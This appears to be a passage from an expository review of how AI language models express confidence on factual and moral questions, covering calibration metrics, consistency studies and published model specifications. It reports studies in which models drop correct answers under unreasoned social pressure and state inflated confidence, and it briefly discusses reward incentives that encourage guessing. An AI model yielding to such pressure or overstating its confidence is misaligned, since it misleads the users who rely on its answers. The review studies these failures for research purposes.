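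Even a perfect model of each group's choices could leave out how much people gain or lose. If everyone in the earlier example chooses consistently, the comparisons show that 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, but not that each person in the first group gains 1 unit and each person in the second loses 10. To learn that, designers would have to ask a different kind of question, like those Pathfinder's builders used to measure their pathologist's utilities. With two groups, designers would also have to decide how one person's units compare with another's, a problem much like comparing value across moral theories.

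## Measuring calibration on facts and on moral questions

Users of an AI system need to know how far to trust the confidence it reports, whether about a fact, a person's wishes or a moral question. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated language model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. For facts, researchers can check this by comparing many answers with an answer key. Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so researchers compare the model's answers with, for example, people's opinions or its own answers to a reworded question.

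### Two scores and what they miss

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, two of which are right. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), we group the answers by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. We then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

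ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225

Lower scores are better on both measures. The Brier score uses the same squared penalty as Lindley's argument for probability, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

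A perfectly calibrated model can still give its users very little information. Six of the ten answers were right, so if the model had stated 60% confidence every time, its ECE would have been 0, but a user could not have told from the stated confidence which answers to check.

| Confidence in the first five answers and the last five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
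| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The last column, AUROC, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first and third rows have the same AUROC because their confidences rank the answers in the same order.

The Brier score combines calibration with this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) used a standard formula to split the score into calibration error and resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. In the first row, a constant 60% would score 0.24. Subtracting 0.04 for resolution and adding 0.025 for calibration error gives 0.225.

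ECE also depends on how we group the answers. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to five answers, all of which are correct, and 90% to five others, three of which are correct. If we group the answers by confidence, the gap in each group is 0.3, so the ECE is 0.3. If we put all ten answers in one group, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is 0.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

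A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to 1. If A has a probability of 0.6 and the other three have a combined probability of 0.2, the model's confidence in A is 75%.

Companies often don't reveal these probabilities, and they are hard to interpret if the model reasons in writing before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) noted that a phrase such as "the answer should be C" in the reasoning strongly biases the probability of the final letter. The model will then almost certainly write C, even if the reasoning was bad.

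Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 12 of 15 answers are A, the model's confidence in A is 80%. This works without access to token probabilities, but it takes 15 queries instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain.

The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model, but the figure may reflect habit more than evidence. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even so, stated percentages were about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and often slightly better, in the three models where the researchers could compare the two.

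Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, rate each of their answers from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Across 38 tasks, the ratings for effort and ability often separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model raised the AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average. To turn an effort rating of 7 into a probability, though, someone must first work out from past results how often answers with that rating are right.

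### Calibration on factual questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading.

To study difficulty separately from subject, the researchers created a test called LifeEval. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses the age at which the person will die and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

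Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It arises when confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. If a model's confidence did not change at all, its overconfidence would rise by about one point for every point of difficulty. The rise was 0.996 points for Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model in the test, but only 0.053 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The average ECE was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for the others.

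Some newer models do about as well as a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence is calibrated but uninformative, and gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

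The researchers treated a low Brier score as a sign of good calibration, but a model can also get a lower score by being right more often. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score even though it was underconfident on all four types of question in the test.

Models are still severely overconfident on harder tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tests AI agents on question answering, reports that leading models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5 used a wider range.

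The largest gap comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and forecast its chance for each. The researchers excluded 13 that had already been solved or were incorrectly stated. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, and it settled nine (10.3%).

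The model settled nine open conjectures, which is impressive mathematics, but its forecasts were poor, with an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351. Stating 50% for every conjecture would have given a better Brier score of 0.25, and stating 10% for every one would have given about 0.09. The forecasts were still useful for choosing what to work on, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

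The design probably made the model look more overconfident than it would have on a random set of problems, because the model picked the conjectures it was most optimistic about. Any forecaster's most optimistic predictions include many that are too high.

### Rewarding right answers and rewarding honest confidence

Training may partly explain overconfidence. Suppose developers give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a 10% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training encourages it to guess. It also has no incentive to state 10% confidence instead of 99%, because the stated figure doesn't affect the reward. If developers deducted 3 points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's average score only when its chance of being right was above 75%.

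Michael and colleagues suggested that training on human ratings may also teach a model to overstate its confidence if raters prefer answers that sound sure.

Developers can instead build a scoring rule into the reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the developers subtract the squared difference between the stated confidence and that score. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 when the model states 100% confidence and 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 when it states 10%. In general, if an answer has a probability p of being right, stating p gives the highest average reward, which is p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability accurately.

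This reward corrects the incentive, but the model still has to learn which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If it can't tell, it will earn the most reward by stating its average accuracy every time, which is calibrated but uninformative. Rewarding only right answers also doesn't always lead to bad calibration. DeepSeek's developers trained R1 largely on whether its answers were correct, and R1 was among the best-calibrated models on LifeEval.

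Both kinds of reward require someone to know the right answer, so developers cannot simply extend them to contested moral questions.

### What should moral confidence match?

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence that a particular lie would be wrong. If we take this literally, about 70% of the acts it rates this way should really be wrong. But nobody can check this for contested cases. Researchers could use cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as torturing someone for fun, but the hard-easy effect suggests that we could learn little about difficult cases from good calibration on these.

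The share of people who think the lie would be wrong is much easier to measure. MYCIN's evaluators similarly counted its advice as correct if experts agreed with it. But the majority can be mistaken, and the share depends on whom researchers ask. If 55% of people think the lie would be wrong, the model's 70% is an error only if it was a prediction of the survey result.

Researchers can also test whether the model gives the same verdict when they reword the question without changing anything morally important. This requires no outside opinion. However, a model that called every lie wrong would pass the test, even if some lies are permissible.

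### Comparing models with people

Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026) compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas. In such dilemmas, someone must decide whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. The researchers asked each model about each dilemma 60 times, varying the question's format and the order of the options, and counted how often it chose to break the rule.

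The models were much more decisive than the people. On 12 of the 20 dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models' answers were that evenly divided on at most four.

Sauter and Schirmer also measured cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when a model almost never chooses an option that many people choose. If 60% of people would break a rule, a model that breaks it 60% of the time gets a penalty of 0.67, and one that breaks it 99% of the time gets 1.85. Claude 3 Haiku's average penalty was 0.76 and GPT-5.1's was 3.4.

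They took the high penalties as a sign of overconfidence, but the comparison does not establish this because the variation in the survey is between different people. A person who answered the same dilemma 60 times would probably choose the same option nearly every time, and disagreement from others would not show that this person was overconfident. The results measure agreement with a survey whose respondents were mostly Europeans under 35. They do show that repeated answers from one model are a poor guide to how people's answers vary.

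Indecision alone does not make a model resemble people. Llama 2 7B was about as indecisive as the people in the survey, but overall it leaned the same way they did on only 30% of the dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer thought its indecision was mostly noise.

People and models also responded to different details. The share of people who would break the rule rose by 12 percentage points when the person in need was a relative instead of a stranger, and by 8 points when the description spelled out the benefits of breaking it. Most of the models reacted more strongly to the stated benefits.

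In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used more than 100,000 texts that nearly 700 people had labeled for moral themes such as care, fairness or loyalty. To handle disagreement among the labelers, they estimated how reliable each person was and calculated a probability for each label, rather than accepting the majority's label.

Suppose a text has a 50% chance of expressing care. One reader, who marks 80% of the texts that express care and 10% of those that don't, marks this one. A second reader, whose rates are 50% and 10%, doesn't mark it. The likelihood ratios are 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 for the first reader and 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for the second. Their product is 4.4, which raises the probability that the text expresses care to 82%. This calculation uses the simple Bayes model from early medical programs, with the same independence assumption, and it also assumes that each text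 has one true label. Reward models that pool people's votes have a similar problem when the voters honestly disagree.

Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top 25% of human readers. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral themes, while people missed 52.7%, but the models also reported more themes that were not there. The researchers asked the models for yes-or-no answers but not for their confidence, so the results don't measure calibration. They also cover only the recognition of moral language, and a model can recognize that a text appeals to loyalty without being able to judge whether loyalty justifies the act.

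### Confident answers under pressure

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (June 2026), Kim and Flanigan tested whether confident answers withstand social pressure. They gave nine models factual and moral questions with two options each. They then repeated each question with a note that leading experts, or nearly all respondents, had chosen a particular option. The note included no reasons.

The table shows how often answers that originally matched the benchmark's label changed when the note favored the other option. Confidence is the token probability of the original answer.

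| Confidence | Factual answers that changed | Moral answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.5–0.7 | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.7–0.9 | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

More confident answers were harder to change on factual questions but not on moral questions, where the least confident answers changed least often. Kim and Flanigan described this analysis as exploratory. Token probabilities were available for only seven of the nine models, and the gap between factual and moral questions at high confidence was not statistically significant when they compared results model by model (p = 0.078).

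The experiment measures how firmly a model keeps an answer, which is different from calibration. Changing an answer after hearing that experts disagree can be reasonable if the experts are real and know more about the question.

The researchers also reported that models could not distinguish good moral pressure from bad. On factual questions, notes favoring the right answer corrected 40.2% of wrong answers, while misleading notes changed 31.8% of right ones. On moral questions, the corresponding figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. But before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, pressure toward the labels should work as well as pressure away from them. Kim and Flanigan did not treat the labels as moral truth, and chance-level accuracy from a model as capable as GPT-4o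 suggests that the labels or the question format may have been part of the problem.

Simple instructions did not get the models to resist misleading notes while still accepting helpful ones. When Kim and Flanigan told the models to judge independently of outside opinion, misleading notes changed only 16.3% of the moral answers that had matched the benchmark, but helpful notes corrected only 17.2% of those that had not. Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised both figures to about 51%.

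### Rewording and repeating the question

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the most extensive of these consistency tests. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged who was at fault in the original posts and in altered versions.

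| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None: the same text again | 8.3% |
| A small, irrelevant edit | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The same story from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Small edits had no more effect than asking the same question again. Retelling the story, for instance in the third person, had a much larger effect, although two reviewers who checked a sample found the central conflict unchanged in every case. Some changes in the model's answer after an added sentence may be reasonable, since a narrator who admits to behaving this way before gives the model new evidence.

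The last three rows probably overstate how often verdicts would change on typical posts. They come from 100 posts chosen so that four verdicts were equally common, which gave extra weight to the two least stable verdicts, that everyone was at fault and that no one was. In the last row, another model also had to infer a verdict from free-form advice, and human reviewers doing the same task agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

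Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict on each of 200 of the posts 15 times, to measure how much the verdicts varied when the question stayed the same. Posts that received mixed verdicts were also more likely to receive a different verdict when the question changed, so disagreement across samples gives some warning that a moral verdict is fragile.

A model can give the same verdict each time a question is repeated and still change it when the prompt is rearranged. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts. Yet moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts on the 100 selected posts. Repeating only the original question would have made those verdicts look much more stable than they were.

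In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on four scenarios and found contradiction rates of up to 78%. For each scenario, they wrote three versions of a question in the style of one moral theory, translated the answers into formal logic, and checked each pair of answers for conflicts.

The 78% figure represents 7 of 9 pairs in one scenario, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. The average across all four scenarios was 25% for questions about duties and 22% for those about consequences.

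Two of the questions about the mother also included arguments for opposite conclusions. In one, the argument was that lying to her would violate a duty to tell the truth, and in the other, that telling the truth would neglect a duty to protect her. Llama's answer to the first was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and its answer to the second was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues used this pair to illustrate an inconsistency, but most readers would probably find the two answers vague rather than contradictory.

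## Stating uncertainty about values honestly

A system that is unsure what is right has to express its uncertainty in a form people can use. It can give a number, choose a word such as "probably", or explain where the uncertainty comes from. MYCIN's builders had to turn a doctor's words into numbers, which lost information. Current AI systems more often have to express something like a number in words, and this loses information too.

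### From words to numbers and back

When MYCIN's experts turned phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to" into certainty factors (CFs), they favored 0.8 and 0.2, apart from certainty itself. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests that 0.8 felt less binding than 0.9, and it links the popularity of 0.2 to the program's cutoff. So some of these numbers may have reflected an expert's reluctance to commit, or the way the program worked, as well as the strength of the evidence. Negative CFs were rare, probably because people tend to mention evidence for a conclusion more than evidence against it.

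Bruce Buchanan wanted firm reference points for phrases such as "weakly suggestive" and "strongly suggestive". In February 1976 he told colleagues that reference points were hard to define when the rules reached conclusions about so many different things, but that they were still desirable. Jan Aikins warned that exact definitions would invite disagreement.

MYCIN's rules gave a word and a number together, as in "suggestive evidence (0.7)". Dropping the number would have hidden large differences in the strength of evidence. Suppose "suggestive" covers certainty factors from 0.4 to 0.7, and two findings are each suggestive evidence for the same conclusion. MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.64 if each is 0.4 and into 0.91 if each is 0.7, but a doctor who saw only the words could not tell these cases apart.

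People also read the same phrase differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in a 1964 essay that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, while a State Department official had assumed they were much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

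Defining the words in advance helps less than one might expect. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how people understood sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns a range of probabilities to terms such as "very likely". Even with the definitions in front of them, readers interpreted the terms differently from the official ranges. Putting the range next to the term in each sentence worked better.

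Moral language adds another ambiguity. "This is somewhat wrong" could mean that the speaker is only somewhat confident the act is wrong, or is sure it is a minor wrong. A percentage removes this ambiguity only if the speaker states whether it measures confidence or severity.

### Whether hedges match a model's confidence

A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I think" or "possibly". Researchers call a hedge faithful if it matches the model's confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. To measure this, they can ask the model the same question several times and compare the share of answers that agree with each other to how certain a reply sounds to a judge. If 60% of the answers agree and the reply sounds 95% certain, the reply overstates the model's confidence by 35 percentage points.

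Gabrielle Liu, Gal Yona and colleagues tested a wide range of models, datasets and prompts in *MetaFaith* (2025). The models largely failed to hedge faithfully, and ordinary instructions to express uncertainty helped only a little. Some methods for improving factual calibration even made hedges less faithful, which is possible because the two goals can conflict. If a model answers each question of a certain kind the same way every time but is right on only 60% of them, a calibrated reply should sound 60% sure, while a faithful one should sound certain.

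Liu and colleagues got better results by prompting a model to reflect on its own confidence. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new answers to the originals 83% of the time.

Faithfulness is a useful standard for moral questions because researchers can measure it without an answer key. But agreement between repeated answers can be misleading. GPT-4.1 usually repeated its moral verdicts, but changed many of them when researchers moved the instructions. A confident tone would have been faithful to the repeated answers while hiding how much they depended on where the instructions were placed.

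### How hedges affect reliance

In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately themselves. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This small change in grammar may matter, perhaps because "I'm not sure" shows whose doubt it is.

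Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. People overestimated it when shown the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

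Both experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when relying less on the model was an improvement. If a hedge makes people less likely to accept a model's view of euthanasia, we can't tell from that alone whether they are better off. We would learn more by testing whether they can explain the main reasons on each side and identify what the model was unsure about.

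### Three levels with reasons

Another proposal is to replace numerical scores with a few verbal levels. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, argued that people often misread percentages. Their system labels the uncertainty of a language model's answer low, medium or high, and a simple rule then decides what to do:

| Uncertainty | Action | Reason given to the user |
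|---|---|---|
| Low | Answer in full, with a disclaimer | The answer uses available data and is not a final judgment |
| Medium | Answer in part and refer to a source | The model's confidence is limited, so check with an expert |
| High | Warn the user and refer to an expert | Uncertainty is high, so consult an expert before acting |

This scheme usefully connects the degree of doubt to an action. A user may not know what to do with "63%", but can follow advice to consult a lawyer. Anyone can also read the rules and change them without retraining the model.

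Atf and Lewis wrote only 20 clinical and legal prompts for the test, and classed six as low uncertainty, eight as medium and six as high. The system labelled 50% of them correctly, and a program that always chose "medium" would have labelled 40% correctly. The system produced an action for every prompt, as expected, because every label has one.

The labels also depended on the model's own wording. Atf and Lewis had designed the system to compare several answers to the same question, but in the test it only searched one answer for certain keywords. In one case the phrase "may not be reliable" led it to mislabel an answer as medium instead of low. Labels derived from a model's hedges won't reflect its confidence unless the hedges do.

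Another problem was that the system warned users and referred them to an expert in 25% of cases about men and none about women. The paper reports in one place that hiding the patient's or client's sex eliminated this gap, and in another that it left a gap of 11 percentage points. The reasons were also fairly hard to read.

Atf and Lewis concluded that rules based on virtues could replace numerical confidence values. Their test does not support that conclusion, because it involved no human users and no comparison with percentages. They wanted to learn whether the reasons improved users' trust, but they did not measure trust. The reasons also come from a fixed list with one entry per level, so a user would get the same sentence whether the doubt was about a drug's side effects or a patient's right to refuse it.

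### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They want Claude to have calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions. Metaethics is about the nature of moral claims, such as whether they can be true or false. By "good values", Askell and colleagues mean sincere ethical concern and the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". They also reject "hedge-everything" answers, and they expect parts of their document to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong" later.

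It is reasonable to ask a model to take several moral views seriously, but nobody can fully check whether its credences in them are calibrated, because there is no answer key. Askell and colleagues did not rely entirely on those credences. They want Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its moral reasoning, since flawed training could have given it mistaken values. Carey's shutdown command had a similar purpose, because it did not depend on the designers describing the possible objectives correctly.

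In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". The models were to state clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. They were also to avoid inventing doubt, so they should simply answer yes if someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

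That version also had a section on expressing uncertainty. A model was supposed to mention its doubt whenever the doubt would or should affect what the user does, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences. It was supposed to use phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. It could give a range for an uncertain quantity, so "100–150 species" was acceptable but "127 species" was not.

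These instructions suit factual questions better than moral ones. OpenAI listed several causes of uncertainty, including outdated information, unclear instructions and unpredictable events, but not doubt about what is right. It told the model to present any opinion a user asked for as "inherently subjective rather than expressing uncertainty". That makes sense for matters of taste, such as which ice cream is best. But if moral claims can be true or false, a model that calls its moral view subjective doesn't tell the user that the view might be mistaken.

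The same version told models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These can differ greatly, since a popular view may rest on weak arguments. If one view gets three paragraphs and another gets one, the user can't tell whether the first is better supported or just more common. Critics had raised a similar concern about the 2024 draft in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. One contributor called the approach "well-intentioned but crude" and wanted models to focus more on the difference between facts and values.

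OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of.

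In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the previous one. He quoted a new passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Uncertainty about a person's wishes therefore does not give the model permission to act on a guess about them.

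### Whose values the documents contain

No such document can be neutral about values. Few people would object to OpenAI's 2025 version treating slavery as settled and euthanasia as open, but drawing that line takes a moral judgment. Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI for dropping its instructions to love humanity and be curious in a cleanup of "style guidance", because he did not consider them matters of style. He also described the Model Spec as a set of duties and rules, while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. If he is right, the two companies have leaned toward different moral traditions.

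A document's principles can also conflict with each other. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 300,000 scenarios that required models to trade one value against another. In more than 220,000 of them, at least two models disagreed significantly. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Scenarios with high disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to have frequent violations by all five models, and the researchers found direct conflicts between the spec's principles. The disagreements show that a user's choice of model can determine the moral advice they get, though they do not show which model was right.

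OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves value judgments that greater intelligence alone cannot settle. OpenAI responds by publishing the rules so that people can challenge them, keeping the number of fixed rules small, and letting users and developers change many of the defaults. It also does not want models to choose which instructions to obey according to what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic responds by explaining its reasoning and continuing to revise its constitution.

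These are good reasons to publish the documents, and people can criticize a written rule more easily than a hidden one. But publication does not make the values neutral, and the companies still decide which criticisms to accept.

### One question, four replies

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether it is wrong to eat farmed shrimp. The system gives a 60% probability that shrimp can feel pain. Its credence that eating them is wrong is 70% if they can and 0% if they can't, so its overall credence is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. Suppose also that 30% of people in a survey said eating them was wrong. All these figures are invented.

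The system could reply with a bare percentage: "There is a 42% chance that it is wrong." This tells the user that the system leans slightly toward "not wrong" but is far from sure. It conceals how serious the wrong would be, and also what the system is unsure about. Another system could reach the same figure for different reasons:

| | Shrimp feel pain | Wrong if they do | Overall | Overall after proof that they feel pain |
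|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 60% | 70% | 42% | 70% |
| Second system | 95% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

The first system's uncertainty is partly about biology, so a good experiment could change its answer a lot, while the second system's is almost entirely moral. A user who sees only the 42% can't tell whether to read a study of shrimp or an argument about ethics.

"This is a complex question, and it might be wrong" is a vague hedge. The user learns little from it except that the system does not consider the matter settled. Kent's colleagues took one phrase to mean probabilities from 20% to 80%, and "might" is no clearer. The same sentence could also come from a system that is withholding a firm view.

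The system could instead report disagreement: "People disagree about this. In one survey, 30% said it was wrong." This is close to what OpenAI's 2025 version recommended for contested questions, and it avoids pushing the user toward the system's own view. The answer tells the user something true about other people but hides the system's 42%. It also doesn't explain why people disagree. Many of the other 70% may believe that shrimp feel no pain, and would change their minds if they learned otherwise. The user might also take the majority's view as evidence that eating shrimp is fine, without knowing whether the respondents had thought about it.

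A reply could separate the three kinds of uncertainty like this: "I think shrimp probably feel pain (roughly 60%), but the evidence is limited. If they do, I lean toward thinking it is wrong to eat them when you have other food (roughly 70%), because causing pain needs a good reason, though I'm unsure how much the pain of such a small animal matters. If they don't feel pain, I see no strong objection. In one survey, 30% of people said eating shrimp was wrong, but some of the disagreement may be about whether shrimp feel pain."

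This reply lets the user revise one part without discarding the rest. A user who accepts the 60% credence that shrimp feel pain, but has only a 20% credence that eating them would be wrong if they do, can calculate an overall credence of 12%. If the user later learns of better evidence about pain, they can change the 60% and keep the moral judgment.

The reply still treats pain as the only issue, so it omits damage to coastal habitats, the treatment of workers and religious rules about food. The figures may suggest more precision than the system has, and "roughly" only partly corrects this. They may also be unfaithful, if the system would give quite different ones for a reworded question. Because this is the longest of the four replies, users may trust it more than it deserves, as participants did with longer explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. A system could reduce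 that risk by stating the two main doubts in a sentence each and providing the figures and the survey only if the user wants them.
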